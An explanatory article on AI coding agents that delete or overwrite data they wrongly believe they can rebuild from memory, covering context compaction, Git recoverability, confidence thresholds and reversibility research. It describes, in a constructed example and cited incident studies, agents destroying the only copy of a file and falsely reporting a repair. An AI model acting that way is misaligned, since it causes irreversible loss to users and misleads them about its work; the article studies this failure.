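# AI Agents That Destroy Data They Wrongly Believe They Can Rebuild

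## What the failure is

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a command line, and reads the results. Agents edit code, manage databases and set up servers, and some of that work requires deleting things. Sometimes an agent deletes or overwrites a file because it expects to rewrite the contents from memory, but that memory is partial, summarised or invented. The replacement then resembles the original but is missing part of it.

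In a constructed example, a developer asks an agent to find out why a web service no longer starts. The fault is in a 400-line configuration file, which the developer has tuned by hand for two years and never saved in version control. The agent reads the file early in the session, finds a misplaced bracket and tries several repairs, each of which causes a new error. An hour later it writes that the file is too damaged to patch and that a clean start will be quicker. It deletes the file and writes a new one. The service starts, and the agent reports that it has repaired the configuration.

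The new file is missing three custom settings that were in the old one. The old file gave one supplier's slow server 95 seconds to answer instead of the default 30. It capped the service at 18 database connections because the database failed at 20. It also kept one customer's records out of a monthly purge. The new file uses the default for all three, and because the defaults are valid, no error message points to the loss. The developer will find out when a request times out, the service goes down or the customer complains.

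### What the agent has to remember with

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the program around the model, sends the model a prompt containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to list a directory. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model sends a final message.

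State is whatever persists between these actions, such as files, database rows, running machines and settings. The configuration file is state, but the text the model read from it is a copy in the prompt, which goes out of date as soon as anyone edits the file.

The prompt also has to fit, along with the model's output, in the context window, which is the text a model can read at once, including earlier messages and tool results. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so a long session can fill the window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the session with something shorter. Bolin writes that in an early version of Codex, the user triggered compaction by hand and the model wrote a summary, from which later turns continued. Codex now compacts automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that carries over the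 model's understanding of the conversation. A developer cannot read that item to check which lines of a file were kept.

Suppose compaction took place during the hour of failed repairs. A reasonable summary would record that the file configures a web service, that it has sections for the network, the database and data retention, and that it has a syntax error near line 210. The model could not recover the number 95 from this summary, although everything in it is correct. The model also has its weights, the trained numbers that hold what it learned before the session. They hold a great deal about how such files usually look, but nothing about a private file that was never in the training data. A model that fills the gap with typical values and treats them as remembered is confabulating, which means it is producing plausible content without intending to deceive.

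An agent can sometimes still read the original text after compaction. When a user has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarise part of a session, the original messages stay in the session transcript, and Anthropic notes that the model can still consult them. The agent can then read a stored copy instead of relying on recall. Errors are harder to catch when the history is gone. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) reports experiments that altered entries in an agent's working memory partway through tasks it otherwise completed. While the conversation history remained, the agent could notice the change, but did not do so reliably. When the altered entry was a fact the agent had noted before clearing its history, the agent never recovered, because it had nothing left to check the note against.

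### What version control can bring back

Version control keeps a history of a project's files. In Git, the system most programmers use, a developer makes a commit, which is a snapshot of chosen files that can be restored later. To include a file in the next commit, the developer stages it, and Git copies its contents at that moment. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* divides the files in a project folder into tracked files, which were in the last snapshot or are staged for the next one, and untracked files, which are all the rest. Developers can also list files for Git to ignore, typically logs and files generated by a build.

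What Git can return after a deletion depends on which of these a file was:

| Status of the file | What Git holds | After deletion or overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Committed, unchanged since | The full contents | One command brings it back |
| Committed, then edited | The last committed version | The later edits are lost, unless staged |
| Staged, never committed | The contents at the moment of staging | Often recoverable, sometimes only by a search of Git's internal storage |
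| Untracked or ignored, never committed | Nothing | Git cannot help |

Git's *Undoing Things* says that committed work "can almost always be recovered", while work that was never committed is probably gone for good. Staged files are a partial exception. *How to recover lost files added to Git but not committed* (The Universe of Discourse, 2016) describes a finished project that was discarded by mistake after it had been staged. The staged copies made recovery possible, but files that had existed only in the working folder would have had to be redone from scratch. Kansas State University's *Staging and Committing* says that a deleted untracked file can't be recovered because the repository has no saved version of it.

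Several everyday commands discard uncommitted work. The shell command `rm` deletes any file it is given. `git restore`, like the older `git checkout --`, discards uncommitted edits in a tracked file. `git reset --hard` does this across the whole project, and Git's *Reset Demystified* describes it as one of the very few cases in which Git destroys data. `git clean` removes untracked files. Git's *Stashing and Cleaning* advises running it first with the option `-n`, which lists the files it would remove without deleting them. The same chapter recommends `git stash --all` as safer because it clears the folder but keeps a copy. Users seldom name these commands, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask them.

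Git protects a project's files only partly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. It points out that Git doesn't cover files outside the project folder or those developers tell it to ignore, which are often sensitive or large, and that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Among the harmful cases whose outcome the researchers could establish, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took the user substantial effort, and 40% involved permanent loss.

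Some harnesses also take their own snapshots. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, but Anthropic explains that it records only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. A user who rewinds the session can undo those edits, but not a deletion made by a shell command. In the constructed example, the configuration file was untracked and the agent used `rm`, so it deleted the only complete copy of the 400 lines.

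### Four conditions

The failure has four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

1. The agent destroys state.
2. It expects to recreate that state.
3. The expectation rests on the agent's own memory and not on a stored copy.
4. The memory is worse than the agent assumes.

Overwriting data destroys it just as deleting it does. In the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, writes were more common than deletions (44% against 39%). In some cases, agents overwrote source files with placeholder stubs or replaced real content with generated data. An overwrite is easy to mistake for an edit because a file with the right name is still there afterwards.

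The second condition is that the agent already plans to rebuild the data when it deletes it. An agent that deletes a file because it judges the file worthless does not meet this condition, even if that judgement is wrong. This is often the hardest condition to establish from outside, because a log that shows a deletion followed by a new file is consistent both with an agent that meant to rebuild all along and with one that noticed the damage afterwards and improvised. Only a statement made before the deletion, such as the remark about a clean start in the example, can distinguish these cases.

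The third condition depends on the difference between restoring a file and rebuilding it from memory. Restoring brings back the original from a stored copy, such as a backup or a commit, so the 95 seconds return even if nobody knows what the file contains. Rebuilding from memory means writing the contents again from what the model has in its context or its weights. The rebuilt file's fidelity is how closely it matches the original, both in its text and in how it behaves. An agent can also combine the two methods. If the developer had committed the file a year ago, the agent could restore that version and rewrite the later changes from memory, and the third condition would hold only for those changes.

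The fourth condition is about whether the agent's assumption matches the truth, so imperfect memory alone does not meet it. If all 400 lines are still in the context window, word for word and up to date, an agent may be right to think it can reproduce them. An agent that remembers little, says so and asks for a copy has not failed either. The condition depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. The definition does not require harm, so the agent has made the same mistake even if the developer turns out to have the file on an old laptop.

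The error can also continue after the deletion if the agent treats the rebuilt version as the original. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) documents similar behavior in computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would. Some agents returned imperfectly to an earlier state, then continued as though they had restored it exactly. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen, and the agent acted as if a font menu were still open. None of these agents was rewriting a lost file from memory, so the similarity is only in how they acted after the attempted recovery.

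### When deleting and regenerating is right

Deleting data in order to recreate it is routine in computing and often correct. A standard for the layout of Unix-like systems requires, in its chapter */var/cache*, that an application be able to regenerate or restore whatever it keeps in that directory, so that an administrator who is short of disk space can delete the files without losing data. Build outputs, the files that a compiler produces from source code, can also be deleted and remade, and Git's documentation lists removing them to get a clean build as a use of `git clean`.

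Here a program regenerates the contents from inputs that are still on the disk. The agent doesn't rely on its memory, and can empty a cache without knowing anything that was in it, so the third condition is not met.

A file's name and location don't reliably show whether it can be rebuilt. AWS's */var (persistent variable system data)* states that erasing data in `/var/cache` causes no loss. Erasing data in the neighbouring directory `/var/lib`, which holds things such as the system's package database, does cause loss. Git's list of ignored files is also unreliable, since it can list a folder of compiled code next to a private settings file. The configuration file in the example looked like something a program could generate, and a program could have generated most of it.

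### Other causes of the same loss

The file in the example could also have been lost for a different reason. If the agent had meant to remove a temporary copy in another folder but typed the wrong path, it would have deleted the wrong target, and how well it remembered the contents would not have affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues attribute 27 of their 290 reports to incorrect use of a tool. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" stands for the home directory in the shell.

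If the developer had instead told the agent to delete nothing in that folder, an agent that deleted files there would have misread or disregarded its permission, even if it could reproduce every line. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the agent ignored an instruction, and 28 in which an instruction had dropped out of the context when the harness compacted a long session. Compaction can therefore remove a file's contents and the order to leave the file alone from the context at once, so a single deletion may have both causes.

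The failure is most similar to, and easily confused with, deleting a file because of a mistaken belief that a backup exists. If an agent deletes a file because it wrongly thinks Git has a copy, it is relying on storage rather than its own recall. It could have checked that belief before the deletion by running `git status`, which would have listed the file as untracked. No such command can check an agent's memory of 400 lines, so the agent can only compare its memory with the file while the file still exists.

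The four conditions describe a pattern that is not an established diagnostic category, and researchers have classified agent failures differently. Zhong and colleagues sort the model's errors into wrong actions, failures to follow instructions, and obedience to text planted by an attacker. They have no category for an agent that overestimates its knowledge of what it deletes. The nearest term in the literature may be "memory confabulation". *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) uses it for agents that write notes on their failed attempts and then keep acting on notes that are confident and wrong. In 16 simulated household environments where the agents stayed stuck, none of their 121 notes mentioned the correct object. Those agents misremembered their task, though, and destroyed nothing.

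*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports 547 confirmed safety failures from the public issue trackers of coding tools, sorted into 33 types of risk. An incident can have more than one label. "Destructive operations" is among the most frequent types, with 134 incidents, and "false assurance", an unverified solution presented with authority, has 50. The deletion in the constructed example would probably get both labels, but neither would record that the agent expected to be able to write the file again.

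## How sure an agent must be before it deletes

An agent can delete a file without being certain that its memory is right, but how sure it must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the agent could guard against one. The usual guard is to copy the file, which takes one command.

### The decision rule

Let q be the probability that the rebuilt file is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of making a copy first. An agent that makes the copy pays c and can restore the original if the rebuild goes wrong. An agent that skips the copy pays nothing with probability q and L with probability 1 − q, so on average it pays (1 − q)L. Skipping the copy is worthwhile only if

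(1 − q)L < c, or equivalently q > 1 − c/L.

Suppose that in the constructed example a copy takes one minute and a wrong rebuild loses the developer a working day, or 480 minutes. Then q must exceed 1 − 1/480, which is about 0.998. One minute is a generous estimate for such a short command. If the copy takes five seconds, the threshold rises to about 0.9998.

C. Chow derived a rule of this form in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it, a classifier should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The classifier needs to know only which side of the threshold its probability falls on. An agent that is somewhere between 60% and 95% sure it can rebuild a file can therefore stop refining its estimate,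 because it should make a copy at any probability in that range. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. An agent that puts an inflated q into the formula can make the wrong decision even if its arithmetic is correct.

The probability q is also specific to the agent. It is the chance that this agent will rebuild the file correctly with what remains in its context window, however easily someone else could. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a similar choice for a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a person first. With the losses assumed in its worked example, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the figures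 are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. A robot with poor accuracy should therefore ask even if a better system could diagnose the fault easily.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to facts that agents carry over from earlier sessions. A delivery address stored sixty days ago may be good enough for sending routine printed documents but not for a valuable item. As the potential loss grows, the best choice can move from going ahead to checking the address, and then to declining without a check, because passing an unreliable check would no longer justify the risk. In one test, the researchers held the action and the evidence constant and varied the size of the loss. Their system checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It took harmful action in none of the high-loss cases, compared with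 64.2% for a version that ignored the size of the loss.

Wang and colleagues also show that a check has value only if its result could change what the agent does. But making a copy lowers the loss from a wrong deletion even if the agent learns nothing by making it.

### How small errors add up

The q in the rule refers to the whole file, and a model can be very accurate on each line yet have a much lower chance of getting every line right. If it gets each line right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a 400-line file is entirely right is 0.999^400, or about 67%. To reach 0.998, the model could get no more than one line in about 190,000 wrong.

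Suppose an agent with this memory believes it has a 99% chance of success. It expects to lose 0.01 × 480 = 4.8 minutes on average by skipping the copy, but the true average is about 158 minutes. Its own estimate should have led it to make the copy, which takes only one minute. If it deletes the file without copying it, it has both misjudged its memory and failed to act on its own estimate. An agent that believes its chance of success is 99.9% expects to lose only about half a minute, so it follows the rule correctly when it skips the copy. It still loses about 158 minutes on average, entirely because its confidence is miscalibrated.

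Besides remembering the contents correctly, the agent must have the correct path, and the file must not have changed since the agent read it. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a similar case for voice assistants, which must judge whether someone is addressing them, who is speaking and what the person said. If the assistant is 95% confident in each judgment, the probability that all three are right is only about 86%.

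The weakest assumption behind the 67% figure is that errors are independent. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of the same calculation for long outputs. At a 1% error rate per token (a word or piece of a word), it implies that a 100-token text is correct only 37% of the time. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become highly predictable. A mistake on an important token also leads to mistakes in the text after it, so errors cluster. Their paper synthesises other people's results, and no one has yet measured all the quantities in their model on one benchmark.

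In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) directly observed that damage clusters. They had 19 models make long series of edits to documents, each followed by an edit that should have undone it. The models preserved the text almost perfectly in some rounds and damaged it badly in a few others, which accounted for about 80% of the total damage.

The effect on the example depends on how the errors fall. In each row below, the model gets 99.9% of lines right on average and a harmful error costs 480 minutes:

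| How the errors fall | Chance of no harmful error | Average loss without a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, and every error is harmful | 67% | 158 minutes |
| Independently, but three in four are harmless | 90% | 46 minutes |
| In blocks of ten lines, all right or all wrong | 96% | 19 minutes |

Taking a minute to copy the file is still the better choice in all three cases. Clustering makes the whole file more likely to be rebuilt correctly, but when the rebuild fails, ten lines are wrong instead of one.

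Errors can also cluster on the lines that matter most. The model might write 397 standard lines perfectly but have only a 50% chance of getting each of the three custom settings right. Its average accuracy would be 99.6% per line, yet it would produce a correct file only one time in eight. Comparing two attempts at the file might not reveal the problem because, as Arbuzov and colleagues explain, a model that lacks a fact tends to make similar mistakes on each attempt. Both versions could contain the default 30-second timeout.

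Some differences are harmless, such as a reworded comment or two settings in a different order. Under the scoring that Laban and colleagues used, changing 200 g of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. For a configuration file, q should likewise be the probability that the new file behaves correctly, unless something else depends on the file's exact text.

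An unnoticed error increases L. The 480 minutes assume that the developer discovers the fault and spends a day repairing it. In the example, the monthly purge could delete one customer's records several times before anyone asks about them. If the loss grows to ten working days, q must exceed 0.9998. An unchecked copy would let the developer recover the old settings, but it wouldn't prevent the harm in the meantime. To prevent that harm, the agent has to compare the new file with the copy, which would immediately show the missing 95-second timeout. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly lost content, whereas the strongest ones mostly corrupted it, and a wrong value is harder to spot than a missing section.

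### What no skill can recover

For some files, q is close to zero no matter how good the model is. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and nothing else in the project narrows them down. Once the agent has deleted the only copy and the text has left its context window, the model can write a string with the right length and format but can only guess the value.

An agent also can't rebuild customer records, measurements or timestamps, because they record events it can't repeat. A model may be able to write an office temperature log that looks typical, but the readings would be invented. Such a log is worse than an empty file, since people may rely on it.

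An agent can derive other contents again. Standard licence text and common configuration sections appear many times in a model's training data, and a project's remaining files often determine what a missing one must contain. Recovery depends on whether the information still exists somewhere the agent can reach, such as another file, the model's weights or the memory of a person it can ask.

A database table can hold both content that an agent can rebuild and content that it can't. Suppose a shop has a customer table with 40,000 rows, one for each customer. The table's schema consists of the names and types of its columns and rules such as "no two customers share an email address". The shop's software refers to the columns by name, so an agent can work out most of the schema from the code, and a missing column will soon cause an error. But the agent can't work out who the real customers are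 from the code, because the software would run equally well with any 40,000 customers. For the same reason, no error message would expose invented ones. The agent may also be unable to rebuild the whole schema, since an administrator may have added a rule by hand that isn't in the code.

Checking only a database's structure can miss a serious loss. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a case in which an agent creates a table, someone else adds a row, and the agent undoes its own work by dropping the table. This deletes the new row, but the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. They count a restoration as exact only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state.

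Laban and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that models handle derivable content better. The models they tested did better on Python code, database schemas and other repetitive documents than on documents with a rich vocabulary that seldom repeats, such as transit data and textile patterns. But the models had the documents in context while editing them, so the experiment did not test recall.

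A better model would probably raise q for the schema, but it would not help with the rows. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues more generally that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, a better planner, prompt or model cannot reduce the resulting harm. Only different tools can, such as ones that make actions reversible by default.

### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with rewards for reaching a goal. Researchers in the field studied irreversible actions years before language models began running shell commands. Their immediate problem was that a robot could push an object out of reach and then learn nothing more until a person put it back.

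Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained an agent to undo its task as well as do it. The agent has two policies, or rules for choosing actions: a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns to the start. They work together as follows:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates how well it could return to the start after that action. If its reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this estimate is the probability of success.
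3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over.
4. If the reset policy fails in a set number of attempts, a person resets the environment.

The estimate in step 2 corresponds to q. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down. A threshold of 0.4 is far below the 0.998 in the file example. The method has no equivalent of L because it treats all manual resets as equally bad.

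If the estimate is too high, the agent goes ahead with an action it can't reverse. This risk is greatest in unfamiliar states, and the agent can't learn to avoid a danger until it has met it or a similar one. Eysenbach and colleagues reduced this overestimation by training several value estimators and comparing their outputs. With only one estimator, an agent learning to push an object failed at the task and still needed many manual resets. They also note that a real robot would have to judge from noisy sensors whether it had returned to the start. If it mistook a slightly different state for the original, it would count a failed reset as a success and become more confident the next time.

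Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, took a different approach, in which the agent loses reward for closing off options. One of their motivating examples is an agent that should remove a computer virus without needlessly deleting files. An earlier kind of penalty asked only whether the agent could still return to a baseline state, so breaking a hundred vases cost no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead considers every state x that the environment could be in:

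penalty = average over all x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

Here R is how easily the agent can reach x, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the version they favour, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step. They tested the penalty in a grid world where the shortest route pushes a box into a corner it can't be moved out of. Agents with the earlier penalty took that route, while agents with the relative penalty learned to go around.

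If the agent wrongly believes that it can still reach the original file's contents after deleting them, the difference for that state is zero and the agent receives no penalty for the deletion. In the implementation, the agent learns R from the transitions it has seen and assumes that the same action always has the same result. One lucky rebuild would therefore lead it to treat a file as recoverable from then on. Exact calculation is also practical only in grid worlds, because it requires comparing every pair of states.

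In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility from the order of events. If one event always comes before another, something irreversible has probably happened in between, as when a glass breaks. They trained a classifier to predict which of two moments in the agent's experience came first. According to *Learning to Undo* (2025), which builds on this method, a classifier score near 1 means the order is fixed and the change is essentially irreversible, while a score near 0.5 means there is no consistent order. One version of the method penalises actions that appear irreversible, and another rejects them so the agent has to choose again.

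The classifier is more reliable when it rates an action as irreversible than when it rates one as reversible. A strongly fixed order shows that an action is hard to reverse under the agent's usual behaviour, but a mixed order does not show that the action is safe. For example, a classifier might be given only file names and trained on sessions in which a file with the same name reappeared after each deletion. It would rate deletion as reversible even if every replacement had lost the original's custom settings.

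*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs each irreversible task with a reversible one of identical layout, so that researchers can tell whether an agent fails because it can't undo its actions or because the task is hard. *POLAR* (2026) applies graded reversibility to language models that use tools, and works out a recovery sequence that a person can inspect before approving an action.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) measures the effort needed to undo actions whose results are uncertain. Its "weak" measure is optimistic because it counts only the successful route that takes the least effort. The agent in the constructed example was similarly optimistic when it wrote that a clean start would be quicker, because it considered only a rebuild that went well. The paper suggests that an agent can refer the decision to a person before taking an action that is reversible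 only in this weak sense.

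## Where the remembered contents come from

An agent that rewrites a deleted file can take the contents from text still in its context window, from a compaction summary or from the model's weights. It can use all three in one file, and the finished text does not show which source each line came from. How closely the new file matches the original depends largely on what happened to the old text between when the agent first read it and when it rewrote the file.

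### Copying from the context window

Copying is most reliable when the whole file is still in the window. A language model writes one token at a time, and a mechanism called attention lets it draw on earlier tokens. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a circuit that uses attention to copy, which they called an induction head. One part of the network adds to each token's internal representation a trace of the token before it. A later part uses these traces to find earlier occurrences of the token the model has just written, and makes the tokens that followed them more likely to come next. If the window contains `supplier_timeout = 95` and the model has just written `supplier_timeout =`, the circuit makes `95` more likely. If six lines of a file begin with `timeout =`, the match is ambiguous, and the model has to use more of the surrounding text to pick the right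 one.

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce a given passage exactly from a document in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the three commercial models tested, succeeded on 97% of code passages and 99% of random key strings, but on only 77% of passages from scientific articles and 56% of contract clauses. The contract task also required the model to find the right clause, put it into a structured format and stop at the right point. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of this task raised its score on contracts from 16% to 96%, so most of its earlier failures were probably not due to an inability to copy.

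Other errors occurred in the middle of a passage. Zhang and colleagues found that these errors were concentrated where the model gave the wrong token only a slightly higher probability than the right one. In one run, a model copying a long random key wrote "p" instead of "P" but got all the surrounding text right. An agent rewriting a password or an access key could make the same mistake.

Models also have more trouble reproducing data when the output is long. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open-weight models to write Python code containing every number from a list of long decimals. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were complete. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of 4,400 runs were complete. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, included every number from lists of 100, but on average only 74% from lists of 300 and 36%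 from lists of 500. Limits on output length may explain part of this, because the best runs stopped at around 270 numbers. But they don't explain why more than half of the 500-number runs contained none of the right numbers.

These failure rates would not apply to a 400-line configuration file, which is much more predictable than a list of random decimals. Many of the models were also small or old by late 2026. But even with the full text in its context, a model that rewrites a file generates it again token by token, which can introduce errors. The shell command `cp` duplicates the stored bytes, so it can copy a file of any length without this risk.

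### When the window holds only part of the file

An agent may have read a file without seeing all of it, because harnesses limit how much text a tool returns. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a file-reading tool that returns up to 2,000 lines by default. The tool in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) returns files of up to 300 lines in full, but only the first 50 lines of longer files, along with the file's total length. The configuration file in the constructed example has 400 lines. The first tool would return all of them, but the second would return only 50 unless the agent asked for more, and all three custom settings could be in the other 350.

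Some tools cut out the middle of long output instead. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* limits shell command output to 30,000 characters, and when output exceeds that limit, it keeps only the first and last 10,000. If an agent prints a 45,000-character file, the output can be missing 25,000 characters from the middle but still begin and end like a complete file.

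Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, analysed 600 published sessions of coding agents. Only 0.92% of tool results were cut off, but 367 of the sessions contained at least one cut-off result. Agents narrowed their request 76.9% of the time when the tool's message explained how to get a smaller result, compared with 44.0% when it only marked the cut. The revised file-reading tool in *AT-AT* (2026) gives more help by reporting the last line shown and where to resume when it reaches its size limit.

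An agent looking for a bug can sensibly request only part of a file, but the rest then goes unread. Most tool results in Kumar and Pandey's sample were also short, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens depending on the model and harness. An agent that reads in such small pieces may work on a file for an hour without ever having all of it in its context window.

The text in the context window can also be out of date. A developer may edit the file during the session, or the agent may change it with a shell command and never read the result. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes guidance that agents should treat anything they have read as cached for the rest of the session, except after edits, outside changes or truncated output. An agent can apply the exception for outside changes only if it learns of them. The harness in *An Empirical Study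 of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) detects such changes by comparing a fingerprint of the file's contents. The check is part of the harness's file-editing tools, so it might not stop an agent from deleting the file with `rm`.

Agents sometimes trust outdated text even when the current version is available. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested projects whose written instructions no longer matched the code. Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of its choices, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, did so in 0.8%. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the old instructions, removing a median of 198 lines. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code to 91.4% across both agents, so they were able to find out what the code did. They may have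 followed the old instructions because they took them to be the developer's wishes, so they might not give the same weight to an old copy of a file.

### What a compaction summary keeps

A coding agent may compact its context several times in one task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the company's first model trained specifically to work across several context windows through compaction, over millions of tokens in a single task. The contents of a file that the agent read near the start may remain in its context only as part of a summary.

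The summary exists so that the agent can carry on working. In *AutoCompact* (2026), it should preserve established findings, the relevant code and workspace state, and the remaining actions, and leave out unnecessary details of earlier exploration. *RECAP* (2026) similarly describes a handoff note covering progress, key observations and possible next steps. Neither summary is meant to hold full copies of the files the agent has read.

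In the constructed example, suppose that these lines are in the context window before compaction, along with the rest of the file:

```
network {
  supplier_timeout = 95     # seconds; their server is slow
}
database {
  max_connections = 18      # database failed at 20
}
retention {
  purge = monthly
  purge_except = customer_4471
}
```

After compaction, the window contains this instead:

```
Task: find out why the web service does not start.
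The configuration file (400 lines) sets up the network, the
database and a monthly purge of old records. It has a misplaced
bracket near line 210. Three repairs each caused a new error.
Next: fix the bracket or rewrite the file cleanly.
```

The agent then deletes the file and writes a new one, which contains these lines:

```
network {
  supplier_timeout = 30
}
database {
  max_connections = 100
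}
retention {
  purge = monthly
}
```

The agent can recover the names of the settings from the service's code, which reads them. But neither the summary nor the code contains the values 95 or 18, so the model fills in ordinary ones. The exception for one customer disappears because the service runs without it.

A better summary could have kept the three values, but that would have required predicting that they would matter. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that details that seem incidental may become necessary later in a long task. When the model wrote this summary, the file was still on disk and the timeout had nothing to do with the misplaced bracket. Omitting the timeout did no harm until the agent deleted the file, because the agent could have reread the file before then.

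Some text survives word for word. *CompactionRL* (2026) rebuilds the context from a summary plus a short stretch of the most recent interaction. In the example, that stretch would probably contain the failed repairs around line 210. The agent would have exact text for the damaged part of the file, possibly in several broken versions, and only a description of the rest.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that common compaction methods fold each old summary into the next, so each round loses more detail. An early summary might record "supplier timeout 95 seconds", a later one "custom supplier timeout" and a third only "network settings". Badly timed compaction can also lose information. In a web research example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a summary made at a fixed interval, in the middle of the model's reasoning, erased four facts the model had already verified and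 left it to guess.

Training can teach a model to write better summaries, but *RECAP* explains that the reward normally depends on whether the whole task succeeded, which makes it hard to tell whether any one summary helped or hurt. If a summary leaves out a setting and the task still succeeds, the omission does not lower the reward.

A harness can also keep the original text outside the context window. Fan and colleagues built one that can replace old tool results with short placeholders, store the full versions and give the model a tool for reading them back. The models they tested rarely used that tool, and having it did not improve their accuracy on coding tasks. Those tasks did not measure how well an agent rebuilds a deleted file, and the stored text might be much more useful for that.

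### What the weights hold

If neither the window nor the summary contains a line, the model has to produce it from its weights. Models can sometimes recite their training data this way. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In a later paper, they found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that models also reproduce more when the passage appears more often in the training data and when the prompt includes more of the preceding text.

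*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were, given a passage from a book, to reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised all or most of several books, but the amount varied widely from book to book. Some models that showed little memorisation overall could reproduce particular passages, possibly because other sources in their training data quoted those passages.

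In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers prompted four commercial models with the opening of a book. They extracted all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most cases, the output matched at least part of the first chapter but then often diverged from the real text. When a model's memory of a text runs out, it keeps writing, and what it writes can be just as fluent.

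Near-copies are also common. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage with a measured probability of zero for an exact copy but 86% for a version within five small edits. A single edit that would hardly matter in a novel could change a port number in a configuration file.

Developers may also train models not to recite. *ParaPO* (2025) did this with models of 8 billion parameters. Long overlaps with the training data became less frequent while short ones hardly changed, and the researchers suspect that the models learned to depart from a memorised text after reproducing a long stretch of it. A model trained this way might be less reliable at reproducing even a standard licence.

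This memorisation doesn't help with a private file, because the weights hold only the general pattern of similar files. Suppose the training data included 10,000 public configuration files for the same service, and most of them set the timeout to 30, but the private file used a different value. An agent that rebuilt the file with a timeout of 30 would be making a good prediction from the public files, but the setting would be wrong.

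The developer's file probably began as a copy of a public template, so the model may reproduce most of the file's lines correctly. The model's errors will tend to be in the lines that the developer had a reason to change.

### How much survives in tests

In the experiment with long series of edits described in the previous section, Laban and colleagues scored how much of a document's content survived after a model made an edit and then reversed it. After one such round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.8%. After ten, they scored 71.5% and 80.9%, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. But 17 of the 19 models preserved Python almost perfectly.

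The experiment tested editing, but the second half of each round trip resembled a rebuild. In one task, the model split an accounting ledger into files by expense category, then merged them back into one file in date order. Each step was a separate session, so the model did not have access to the original ledger during the merge. But it did have files that were supposed to contain every entry, which is much more than a compaction summary provides.

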